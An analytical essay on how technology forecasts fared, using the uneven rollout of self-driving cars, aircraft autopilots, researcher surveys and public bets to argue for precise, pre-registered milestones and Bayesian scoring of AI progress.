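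Google's car project originally planned to start with driver assistance. Waymo's then chief executive, John Krafcik, said the company had seen highway driving as a quick way to get on the market (Dave, 2017, *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*). Google called the system "AutoPilot" (Matousek, *Google's self-driving car project stopped working on a system*).

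Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes how Google employees outside the project tried the software on their commutes in late 2012. They drove a Lexus onto the freeway, settled into a lane and switched the system on. They had promised in writing to pay attention all the time, and they knew a camera was filming them. Everyone said the commute became less tiring, but one man turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone. In 2017, Waymo showed reporters footage, which it dated to 2013, of people napping, putting on make-up and playing with their phones. Krafcik said the company gave up on the product a couple of days after the nap.

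Google had considered ways to keep drivers alert, but the research on handing back control was discouraging. In one study, drivers needed five to eight seconds to take over safely. In another, some took up to 17 seconds, during which a car at 65 mph travels about 0.3 miles. Even a driver who reacts quickly may not understand what the surrounding traffic is doing. Google also wanted to serve people who can't drive, which driver assistance could never do.

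This is a company's own explanation of its strategy, and it appeared in the month Tesla released Autopilot. Still, it fits Bainbridge's argument about leaving people to deal with the abnormal cases, and Tesla's later recall over inattentive drivers. It also suggests that progress within Level 2 can make the stage more dangerous for a while, because a driver who has to help the software every mile keeps paying attention, while one who has to help only every thousand miles probably won't be watching when the time comes.

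Tesla removed the driver from some of its cars after years of selling Level 2 systems, so Google's choice wasn't the only one that could work. But neither company used Level 3 as an intermediate stage.

### What happened to Level 3

A Mercedes with the Drive Pilot system was the first Level 3 car to meet the international requirements. Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* reports that Mercedes met them in December 2021 and offered the system in Germany from May 2022. Waymo had opened its Level 4 taxi service in Phoenix 19 months before the German launch.

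| Type of system | Example | When the public could first use it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | Tesla Autopilot | October 2015 | Widely sold, and increasingly capable |
| Level 4 | Waymo in Phoenix | October 2020 | In about 14 US metropolitan areas |
| Level 3 | Mercedes Drive Pilot in Germany | May 2022 | Dropped from the updated S-Class |

Drive Pilot let drivers look away from the road, but only in very restricted conditions. In Germany it worked at up to 60 km/h, later 95 km/h. Jacobs explains in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that the American version was limited to certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, at up to 40 mph. Customers had to buy the hardware and then pay $2,500 a year for a system that would have been almost no use to someone whose commute normally moved at motorway speed.

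Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class at the beginning of 2026, blaming weak demand and high production costs. According to auto motor und sport's *Keine Level-3-Autonomie mehr*, the old hardware also lacked the computing power for even 100 km/h. Mercedes had ended its contract with Luminar, which made the laser sensors and later went bankrupt.

BMW had much the same experience. Its Level 3 option cost €5,110 in Germany, according to BMWBLOG's *BMW Explains Why It’s Dropping Level 3 Self-Driving Tech* (2026). The system worked at up to 60 km/h, but not in roadworks, at toll plazas, or in rainy or wintry conditions. BMW replaced it with a Level 2 system that costs €1,450 in another of its models and works in far more places, though the driver has to keep watching the road. In November, Padeanu's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026) reported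 that BMW still wasn't offering Level 3 on the updated 7 Series but was continuing to develop it. Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Fiat, shelved its Level 3 system before any customer could buy it, according to 快科技's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026).

Level 3 is expensive for what it offers. Once the driver may look away, the manufacturer takes on responsibility for the driving. According to auto motor und sport's *BMW streicht Level 3 im 7er zur Modellpflege*, that requires extra sensors, a more powerful computer, and much more testing and documentation. The manufacturer has to pay for these even if the system works only in traffic jams. A robotaxi company has similar costs but saves a driver's wages, while the owner of a Level 3 car has to stay in the driver's seat and gains only some free time.

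Mercedes may bring back Level 3. Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* reports that the company plans to skip it and go straight to Level 4 sometime after 2030. Auto.cz disputes this, pointing out that Mercedes has repeatedly said it is working on a new Level 3 system for speeds up to 130 km/h. Mercedes chief executive Ola Källenius expected Level 3 to return in two to three years. According to WardsAuto, Mercedes is working on both levels and has been testing a robotaxi version of the S-Class in Abu Dhabi.

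Mercedes calls its new driver assistance "Level 2++". SAE does not allow fractional levels, since a driver either has to supervise or doesn't, but much of the progress has been within Level 2, as the label suggests. Level 2 systems now change lanes, handle junctions and follow a route through a city. A milestone list with no entries between Level 2 and Level 3 would have missed these advances.

### Aircraft autopilots

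Aviation has spent decades at a stage that people might have expected to be temporary. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Forces That Shape AI’s Uneven Progress* describes three stages of automation, in which machines first assist people with routine tasks, then reshape their jobs, then replace them. Autopilots have been standard since the 1980s and can land an airliner in poor visibility, but two pilots still sit in the cockpit and now spend much of their time managing systems. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency doesn't expect full autonomy in commercial aviation until after 2050.

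The article concludes that the barrier is regulation, passengers' wish for a human in charge, and the near-zero tolerance for error, rather than raw capability. Ruling out capability seems a little too strong, because the article also lists the need for quick, unscripted decisions, and a machine that can't make those lacks a capability. An autopilot that handles every normal flight may still fail orders of magnitude more often than passengers would accept.

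Savings on wages probably matter as well. Two pilots can serve 180 passengers, so removing them would save fairly little per passenger. A taxi driver serves one or two passengers at a time, and the driver's wages make up a large part of the fare. The incentive to automate is therefore much stronger for taxis, even though they have to deal with pedestrians and cyclists.

Many older airliners carried a flight engineer as well as two pilots, until automation and better instruments made that job unnecessary. Cargo and military aircraft are moving towards full autonomy faster than airliners because they carry no passengers. Replacing pilots therefore involves several milestones, some of which may come decades before others.

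### The order that AI researchers expected

Experts have also predicted when AI will manage many different tasks, which gives a broader test of order than driving alone. In 2016 AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, helped survey 352 machine-learning researchers. Each median below is the year by which they gave AI an even chance of managing the task.

| Task | Median forecast in 2016 | Has AI done it by late 2026? |
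|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop worker | About 2022 | Not clearly |
| Write a high-school essay that would get high marks | 2026 | Yes, within a year or so of ChatGPT's release |
| Do a truck driver's job | 2027 | Only on some routes |
| Do a retail salesperson's job | 2031 | No |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | About 2050 | Very probably |

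The researchers expected AI to do laundry nearly three decades before it could compete in the Putnam mathematics competition, but mathematics came first. They also expected truck driving and retail work to come before the Putnam. Moravec's paradox would predict these reversals, but people who worked on AI for a living still got the order wrong.

The survey used two standards for whether a task counted as achieved. A task such as folding laundry or winning the Putnam was "feasible" once one of the best-equipped laboratories could build a system for it within a year. A job such as truck driving counted only when machines could do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Laundry and the Putnam can therefore be compared fairly with each other, but truck driving had to meet a harder standard. The company Aurora began carrying freight in driverless trucks in Texas in 2025, which might satisfy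 the laboratory standard for highway driving but is a long way from replacing truck drivers at a lower cost.

Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, respondents gave an even chance that AI would be able to do every task by 2047. When asked about every occupation instead, they gave an even chance by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second milestone should not come later than the first, yet the researchers put it 69 years later.

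### Levy and Murnane's left turn

In 2004, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane made one of the best-known forecasts about driving. They argued that computers were good at work that people could reduce to rules, and gave driving as an example of work that people couldn't. They found it hard to imagine anyone writing down the rules for turning left across oncoming traffic, because the driver has to take in so much at once.

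This looked reasonable in 2004. That year DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a desert race for driverless vehicles, and the best entrant covered about seven miles of a course of roughly 140 miles. But five vehicles finished the race the following year, and by 2010 Google was testing cars on ordinary roads with people ready to take over.

Levy and Murnane's forecast was out of date within about six years as a claim about capability, but it did much better as a claim about deployment, since sixteen years passed before the public could ride in a driverless taxi in Phoenix. They were also largely right that nobody could write out all the rules for driving, but they wrongly assumed that someone would have to, when a neural network can learn from examples. People who argue that AI won't soon do a certain job often have a particular method in mind, and they can turn out to be wrong because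 somebody finds another.

### Christiano's bets

Paul Christiano was too optimistic about self-driving cars. In early 2016 he bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. Almost everyone he spoke to disagreed, so he made about a dozen similar bets. He put the probability at 60% in April 2016 and below 50% by 2018. In July 2023, Phoenix was the only city that clearly counted.

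The others were debatable. A reader who replied to his account listed up to eight cities where Cruise was operating or might soon be. But several of these services had waiting lists, and in San Francisco many customers could use Cruise only at night and in half the city. Cruise stopped driverless rides everywhere about three months later, so a generous count would not have stayed accurate for long.

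Christiano, who had spent only 10 to 20 hours learning about the field, thought that 30–40% would have been a better estimate in 2016. He considered 10% about as unreasonable as 60%, because seven years is a long time and the result depended on things nobody could foresee, including the pandemic.

After losing, he made a new forecast that the public would be able to hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest US cities in about 2.5 years, around the start of 2026.

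Waymo opened in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando in February 2026, bringing its total to ten cities by its own count. It was already in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and Miami. All but Orlando are among the 50 largest cities by population. San José, which Waymo serves as part of the San Francisco Bay Area, would be the tenth from that group. If San José is excluded, the tenth was whichever of Nashville and San Diego opened first, and Waymo was serving both by October.

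The forecast was good whether or not San José counts. It was late by a month or two if San José is included and by less than a year otherwise. The new cities admitted only selected riders at first, so requiring a service open to everybody would give a later date. Some luck was probably involved, since Christiano had changed his answer from two years to 2.5 within a minute of posting it and told readers to take the change as a sign of how stable the estimate was.

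He also had a stricter version of the bet in mind, in which the cars had to be able to serve more than half the commutes in each city. His median date for that version was about a year later. Waymo's total operating area makes it doubtful that ten cities would pass yet.

The original milestone, ten US cities of any size, took nearly ten years from April 2016 instead of the seven and a quarter the bet allowed. That is a miss, but a much smaller one than the popular story about self-driving cars suggests.

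### Musk and Brooks

Much of that story comes from Elon Musk. In *AGI Has Been Delayed*, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has been sceptical about driverless cars for years, quotes a 2019 summary of Musk's promises by the journalist Victor Luckerson.

| Year | What Musk predicted | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Teslas with "complete autonomy" | 2017 | Customers' cars still need supervision in late 2026 |
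| 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | 2017 | Had not happened by May 2019 |
| 2017 | People can safely sleep in their Teslas | About 2019 | Owners still have to watch the road |
| 2019 | A million cars that nobody needs to pay attention to | 2020 | 1,507 Teslas registered for driverless use in Texas in November 2026 |

Brooks replied to the last of these by forecasting that there would be no driverless Tesla taxis on 31 December 2020. To count, a taxi had to operate without a safety driver, let paying members of the public choose the destination, and share ordinary streets with human drivers. He was right, and nobody could dispute it because he had specified exactly what would count.

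His broader scepticism has held up less well. In the same essay he doubted that driverless cars would be on the roads in the next few years, but Waymo opened its service in Phoenix 17 months later. He also wrote that such cars would probably require changes to roads and communication between vehicles. Waymo's cars need detailed maps, but they drive on ordinary streets.

Brooks published a list of dated predictions at the start of 2018 and scores them himself every January. One said that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders freely choose pick-up and drop-off points, even within a restricted area, before 2032. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in 2024, so on a plain reading the prediction was about eight years too pessimistic.

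Other forecasts are hard to score because their terms are vague. Brooks quotes Chris Urmson, who once led Google's car project, as saying that driverless cars would come onto the roads slowly "over the next 30 to 50 years". Brooks took this as a date for Level 5. A reader replied by citing other interviews. In some, Urmson expected small deployments within five years, and in others he expected tens of thousands of vehicles in that time or less. The small deployments came on time, but even in 2026 Waymo had only about 3,800 cars, well short of tens of thousands. Urmson's forecasts could therefore be judged too pessimistic, too optimistic or accurate, depending on which statement is used.

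A less famous set of forecasts from 2018 has the best record. Their author, who reviewed them on the Effective Altruism Forum five years later, had given a 90% chance that people would not be able to buy self-driving cars by 2025, and a 90% chance that the cars would appear as taxis years before individuals could own one. He also expected a slow, city-by-city expansion. All of this still looks correct in late 2026. His claim that self-driving was 100% solvable is less impressive because it had no date, so nothing could have proved it wrong.

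He got the order right because it follows from how the two businesses work. A taxi company can choose its streets, maintain its cars every night and spread the cost of expensive sensors over many rides. A private owner wants a car that can go anywhere. The SAE levels give no similar reason to expect Level 3 to go on sale before Level 4.

### Why the forecasts missed

Technical difficulty explains most of Tesla's delay. In 2015 Musk allowed one extra year for regulators to approve the cars, but the software was still far from ready by then. Regulation wasn't the main limit on the speed of Mercedes's Drive Pilot either, because international rules had allowed Level 3 at up to 130 km/h since 2023 and Mercedes never got beyond 95 km/h. Regulation mattered far more for airliners.

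BMW's Level 3 system shows that cost can stop a stage even when the technology works and is legal. Technology forecasters tend to ask when something will be possible, and less often whether anyone will pay for it or whether a cheaper product from the previous stage will be good enough.

Overconfidence is harder to measure, because the most prominent forecasts aren't a fair sample. Christiano says most people he spoke to in technology and universities thought a 50% chance of reaching ten cities by 2023 was too high, and three people who worked on self-driving cars thought it was crazy. He attributes the impression of wild optimism to Musk, vague headlines and high company valuations, which can make sense even if success is unlikely. If he is right, the claim that "the experts said we'd all have driverless cars by 2020" is largely a myth. But his evidence comes from his own conversations, and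 people who agree to bet against an optimist aren't a fair sample either.

### How much one technology can show

Suppose an optimist gave ten cities by July 2023 a 60% chance and a sceptic gave it 10%. The optimist thought a miss was 40% likely, and the sceptic thought it was 90% likely. The miss therefore favours the sceptic by a factor of

$$\frac{0.9}{0.4} = 2.25$$

Someone who had trusted them equally beforehand should now give the sceptic about 69% of their trust, which is a modest change. Twelve independent misses of the same kind would favour the sceptic by $2.25^{12}$, or nearly 17,000, to one. Christiano's dozen or so lost bets count as little more than one because they were all about nearly the same event. Musk's promises are also closely related, because each failed for much the same reason as the last.

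The history of self-driving cars is good evidence against treating a numbered scale as a schedule. It also supports giving a wide range of dates and checking whether a stage will be worth paying for. It doesn't support adding a fixed number of years to every AI forecast. The researchers surveyed in 2016 predicted dates for mathematics that were far too late, and adding a few years because self-driving cars were delayed would have made the error worse.

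Christiano made only a small adjustment. In 2023 he gave about a 30% chance that by July 2033 there would be AI with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert. This was close to the figure he thought he should have given driverless taxis in 2016. The people he knew in the car industry had thought 30% was too high for driverless taxis, but the AI researchers he most respected thought it was too low for AI.

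## How to track progress with milestones

Christiano could score his lost bets because he had written down a probability, a date and a number of cities. People who disagree about AI in general can do the same in five steps:

1. Name the question. "How fast is AI moving?" is too vague to settle an argument, but "Will AI do most of the research at a leading AI company by the end of 2029?" could settle one.
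2. Choose milestones on which the rival views predict different things.
3. Fix the wording of each milestone and the source that will settle it.
4. Write down how likely each view makes each milestone before anyone knows the result.
5. Review the list on dates set in advance.

A milestone can meet all of Newman's criteria and still not help settle an argument if both sides expect it. Waymo gave about 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September 2026. If that number doubled every 6.6 months, the average rate for Waymo's paid rides up to March, it would reach about 7.4 million a month by December 2027. If it doubled every 20 months, as California's growth over the past year implies, it would reach about 2.6 million. A threshold of 2 million wouldn't help decide between these forecasts, because both exceed it, but a threshold of 4 million would.

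Agreeing on a milestone's data source matters as much as agreeing on its wording. *AI Economic Indicators*, a set of Stanford Digital Economy Lab dashboards on AI's economic effects, compares recent surveys of how many people use generative AI at work. Hartley and colleagues found a decrease, while Gallup and another group of researchers found continued growth towards 50%. Two people who had agreed only on "half of all workers use AI" could each later pick the survey that suited them. They should also agree on what happens if the source stops publishing or changes its method, as Epoch AI did when it corrected FrontierMath.

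Eli Lifland, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, outlines his and Kokotajlo's median dates for AGI since 2018. He separates the output of their models from their "all-things-considered" forecasts, which adjust for what the models leave out. This is sensible, because a forecaster with two unlabelled numbers could later take credit for whichever proved more accurate.

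The review dates are easy to neglect because companies announce the milestones they reach, but nobody announces when one is missed.

### How far one milestone should move an opinion

Suppose the fast view is that AI will do most of the research at a leading AI company by the end of 2029, and the slow view is that it won't. Someone who finds them equally plausible gives each 50%. The chosen milestone is that AI leads half of one company's research by the end of 2027. The fast view gives this an 80% chance and the slow view gives it 40%. (All these numbers are invented.)

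| | Fast view | Slow view | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone arrives | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Milestone doesn't arrive | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.40 |

If the milestone arrives, only the top row still matters, and the fast view's share of it is

$$\frac{0.40}{0.60} \approx 67\%$$

If the date passes without it, the fast view's share of the bottom row is

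$$\frac{0.10}{0.40} = 25\%$$

A miss changes the probability of the fast view more than a success does, because success was fairly likely under the fast view and close to even under the slow view. The average of the two results, weighted by their chances, is 0.6 × 67% + 0.4 × 25%, which is 50% again. Someone who expects the review, on average, to push them towards the fast view should therefore move partway towards it now.

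They don't have to wait for the deadline either. If both views spread their probability evenly over two years, the chance of not reaching the milestone in the first year is 60% under the fast view and 80% under the slow view. A first year without the milestone should lower confidence in the fast view to about 43%.

### Milestones with a common cause

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra nearly saturated FrontierMath Tier 4 and set a record on ARC-AGI-3. Suppose a high score on each test had been a milestone, again with an 80% chance under the fast view and 40% under the slow view. Each success then favours the fast view by two to one. Multiplying the two ratios gives four to one, or 80% for the fast view if both views started out equally likely.

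That would be right only if, under each view, passing one test didn't make passing the other more likely. But one strong model can pass both tests within days. Once it has passed the mathematics test, its chance of passing the puzzles might be 95% under the fast view and 90% under the slow view. Passing the puzzles then favours the fast view by only 0.95 to 0.90, which raises the probability of that view from 67% to about 68%.

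The mistake grows with the length of the list. Misses can also share a cause, as Christiano's lost bets did. For example, a shortage of chips could delay a whole list of research milestones.

To avoid double-counting related milestones, a reader can estimate how likely each milestone is under each view, given everything that has already happened. If that is too much work, a rougher method is to group milestones by cause and count each group about once. It also helps to choose milestones that depend on different things, such as a model's test score, a regulator's permission and a firm's decision to stop checking the work.

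### Stanford's economic tracker

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* applies fixed rules to twelve economic indicators, so nobody has to decide after the fact whether a change was large enough to count. The title comes from the economist William Nordhaus, who asked in 2021 whether growth in information technology would cross a boundary after which the whole economy would grow ever faster. He proposed six signs of this and concluded that the boundary was not near.

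The lab kept three of his signs: faster productivity growth, a rising share of income for the owners of capital, and a rising share of information technology in the capital stock. It dropped two because they are hard to measure. It also dropped the ratio of capital to output, because automation could raise or lower it. It then added output, interest rates, energy and a measure of how much human work remains in each industry's supply chain.

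That last measure is the share of spending on a finished product that goes to owners of capital rather than workers, counted across the whole supply chain. If $400 of the price of a $1,000 server eventually pays wages, including those of miners and drivers, the share is 60%. At 100%, machines would be making more machines with no paid human work, which is close to the later milestones on Cotra's list.

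The lab grades each indicator as follows:

- It arranges the indicator so that an increase points towards takeoff. A share $s$ cannot go above 100%, so the lab replaces it with its logit, $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, which has no upper limit. On this scale, going from 50% to 60% is as large a change as going from 90% to about 93%.
- It fits a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually from 1997, and allows for the way one period's deviation from the trend carries over into the next.
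- It simulates thousands of possible later paths, assuming that the trend went flat in 2010.
- It compares a one-year moving average of the real data with the simulated range. At or below the 20th percentile, the evidence is contradictory. From the 80th it is mild, and from the 95th it is strong. Anything between the 20th and 80th is neutral.

The lab's readings in June 2026 were:

| Grade | Indicators |
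|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Information equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, labour productivity, total factor productivity (output that extra labour and capital don't explain) and energy use; the ten-year real interest rate; capital's supply-chain share in electronics and in the highest-ranked industry |
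| Contradictory | None |

Two strong readings and no contradictory ones are weaker evidence of a takeoff than they may sound. Both indicators continue upward trends that were already under way. The lab compares the data with a flat line from 2010, so an indicator that rose before 2019 and then only kept its gains can score well. The lab chose this baseline because it counts a persistent trend as evidence, but the grade can't show that AI caused the trend.

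Some indicators would also score well by chance. Under the lab's rules, each has about a 20% chance of a mild or strong grade even if nothing has changed since 2010, so one would expect two or three such grades out of twelve. The actual count of five is somewhat higher, but the indicators overlap. For example, two of the five include software.

By November, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab had renamed its Takeoff Tracker the Transformation Tracker. The tracker's summary still reports "no decisive evidence" of a transformation. That seems fair, because the growth and productivity figures that matter most are all neutral.

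The tracker would give little warning if research automation came first, because AI's part of the economy would start too small to move output or productivity much. The one-year averages add a further delay, since even a sudden jump in national productivity growth would show only a quarter of its full effect after three months. The equipment and electricity indicators would probably rise earlier, since faster research needs data centres, but ordinary demand for chatbots raises them too.

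This results from the lab's choice of direct measures of economic impact over "more leading, speculative indicators". Its director, Erik Brynjolfsson, said at the June launch of the wider project that people should not rely on lagging indicators (Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026)). Some of the lab's other dashboards should show changes sooner. One already shows falling employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI. The tracker is better suited to checking claims that AI has already transformed the economy.

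### What Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil expected

In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 written dialogue on the forum LessWrong, Cotra, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil (then at Epoch AI) quantified how much future milestones would change their minds. Habryka first asked how soon AI would be able to do 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median answer was 4 years, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

Kokotajlo then sketched a six-stage scenario, and for every stage the participants each estimated the chance of "AGI by 2027" if events had followed the scenario up to that point.

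| Stage in the scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Before any of it happens | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. Early 2024: a bigger model than GPT-4 that can use a mouse and keyboard | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2. Mid-2024: a version trained as a general assistant that works in the background | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. Early 2025: a still bigger model that plays some new games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
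| 4. Mid-2025: millions treat it as a co-worker, and some claim that it doubles AI researchers' productivity | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. Early 2026: AI does nearly all the research at its developer | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6. Mid-2026: superintelligent AGI | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil roughly agreed on how strong the evidence from the first four stages would be, and disagreed mainly in their starting estimates. Those stages multiply Kokotajlo's odds by 9, Cotra's by 12 and Erdil's by about 7. Erdil may look much harder to persuade than Cotra if the changes are measured in percentage points, because his estimate rises by only 24 between the start and stage 4, while Cotra's rises by 55.

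Stage 5 is the exception, multiplying Erdil's odds by more than 40 and the others' by only about 2. Much of the difference came from Kokotajlo's wording. He had written that the AI was "basically doing all the work by itself", which Erdil took to mean running the whole laboratory. Erdil said he would have been below 95% if the AI did only the research and development.

In a 2026 comment on *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo judged that the world had roughly reached stage 4, a few months later than in the scenario. He noted that models still couldn't learn continually from their work, an ability stage 4 had included. Others in the discussion put the world between stages 3 and 4, partly because programmers used AI as a co-worker far more than anyone else did. Stage 5 does not seem to have happened by late 2026. Anthropic's August rating classed none of its research as free of human involvement, and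 OpenAI's agents still needed help with most of the longer tasks.

If stage 4 had arrived, the three should have held the estimates in that row, but one participant in the discussion thought all three had lower ones. Erdil no longer remembered how he had interpreted the stage. He thought he must have pictured something more impressive, because progress by 2026 was faster than he had expected in 2023 but not fast enough to justify going from 6% to 30%. He had warned during the dialogue that the stages were too vague to judge. "AGI by 2027" was also vague, because nobody fixed a definition of AGI. The exercise shows how hard it is to hold people to their updates when the third step is missing.

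Erdil's description of a typical future is much easier to score because it contains numbers. He expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, in perhaps five years, and AI companies to be earning around $30 billion a year in ten years. AI models reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, less than two years later. In August 2026 The Business Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*). Erdil had already cut his median for remote jobs from 40 years to 30 in 2025. He didn't cut it further because he thought AI's ability to stay coherent over long tasks had improved only about as fast as he had expected.

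Around the start of 2025, Cotra wrote that AI agents were improving on tasks of a few hours almost twice as fast as she had expected, which shortened her timelines. But she had also expected an assistant that could book flights and do simple shopping well enough for her to use, and its absence partly offset that change. Kokotajlo thought the absence hardly mattered, since he expected widely useful assistants only a year or two before superintelligence. This disagreement is a good reason to record a separate probability for each view instead of agreeing on a single weight for each milestone.

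One test between Kokotajlo and Erdil is still unresolved. Kokotajlo has many ideas for machine-learning experiments but doesn't write code. In late 2023 he expected that within four years AI assistants would be able to replace the engineers he would need for most of these experiments, while Erdil thought this probably wouldn't happen within fifteen. Kokotajlo proposed that whoever turned out to be wrong by late 2027 should move towards the other's view. The predictions are far enough apart to make the test useful, though Kokotajlo would more or less be judging the result himself.

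Kokotajlo and others have repeated the exercise several times. Participants found having to write out the future they thought most typical more valuable than the discussion, so later versions consisted mostly of writing.

### Human labour per unit of output

Nobody can observe Cotra's thresholds directly. A more practical measure of autonomy in a deployed system is the human labour that remains for each unit of output:

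$$\text{labour per unit} = \frac{\text{hours of human work}}{\text{units of acceptable output}}$$

For a taxi fleet, labour can be measured per completed ride. Suppose a human driver spends 30 minutes on each ride, including the wait and the empty drive between passengers. A robotaxi with a safety driver needs as much labour. In California, Waymo's cars need about four remote-assistance stops per 100 rides. If each stop takes five minutes of labour, that adds 0.2 minutes per ride. The cars average about 24 rides a day, so an hour of daily cleaning, charging and repair per car would add 2.5 minutes per ride. On these assumptions, a driverless ride takes less than a tenth of the labour of a ride with a human driver, and nearly all of that labour is depot work.

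The result depends on whose hours are counted. If 2,500 engineers each worked 40 hours a week on the software and the fleet gave 640,000 rides a week, their work would add about nine minutes of labour per ride. That figure would fall as the fleet grew, even if the cars became no more autonomous. Operating labour and development labour are therefore best reported separately.

For a coding agent, the unit could be a software change that the project accepts and still keeps three months later. For example, 100 changes might each take a programmer three hours by hand. With the agent, a person would spend 10 minutes explaining each task and 20 minutes checking the result, then redo the failures from scratch.

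| Agent's success rate | Human hours per change |
|---|---|
| No agent | 3.0 |
| 46% | 2.1 |
| 80% | 1.1 |
| 95% | 0.65 |

At 95%, people spend 30 of the remaining 39 minutes explaining and checking, so a better agent would save little more unless they also checked less. If the firm stopped checking, labour would fall to 10 minutes per change, but one change in twenty would be faulty. The measure therefore needs a failure rate alongside it, because otherwise a firm that skips checks would appear to have an excellent agent.

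Firms seldom publish these hours. Miles per remote-assistance stop and the share of tasks that agents finish without help are rough public substitutes.

### A sample list

The list below uses existing sources, and the latest figures are from 2026. Anyone using it should add a column for each view's probability of each milestone before the first review. The thresholds are suggestions, and rival forecasters may need to move them to levels where their predictions differ. The three research milestones depend on much the same advances in AI models, so if they are reached together, they should count as little more than one milestone.

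| Area | Exact wording | Latest figure | Source that settles it | Leads or lags | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Waymo gives at least 4 million driverless rides in California in one calendar month by 31 December 2027 | 1.5 million (September) | California Public Utilities Commission data | Lags capability; leads job losses among drivers | Covers one company in one state, where a regulator could halt growth |
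| Deployment | Waymo's California cars average at least 1,000 miles per remote-assistance stop over a full quarter by 31 December 2027 | 206 miles (third quarter) | Waymo's reports to the same regulator | Leads a fall in labour per ride | Waymo could change what it counts as a stop |
| Research | OpenAI reports that agents completed at least 70% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help in one month by 31 December 2027 | 35% (October) | OpenAI's published measurements | Leads faster AI research | OpenAI chooses the tasks and grades itself |
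| Research | Anthropic rates at least 10% of its AI research at AL5, and an outside evaluator agrees in writing, by 31 December 2028 | None (August) | Anthropic's R&D Automation Index and the evaluator's report | Leads changes in the wider economy | Claude assigns the ratings, and evaluators may disagree about what counts as a task |
| Research | METR reports that its staff found useful at least half of the AI evaluations that one model designed, by 31 December 2028 | None (November) | A METR report | Leads the automation of research judgement | Relies on a few judges, and METR may not repeat the test |
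| Wider economy | At least 40% of US firms report using AI in the past two weeks by 31 December 2028 | 22% | US Census Bureau survey | Lags capability; leads productivity | Counts a firm that uses AI once as much as one that depends on it |
| Wider economy | The tracker grades both output growth and labour productivity growth as strong in three monthly updates in a row by 31 December 2030 | Both neutral (June) | Stanford Digital Economy Lab | Lags | Would arrive late, and a rebound from a recession could trigger it |
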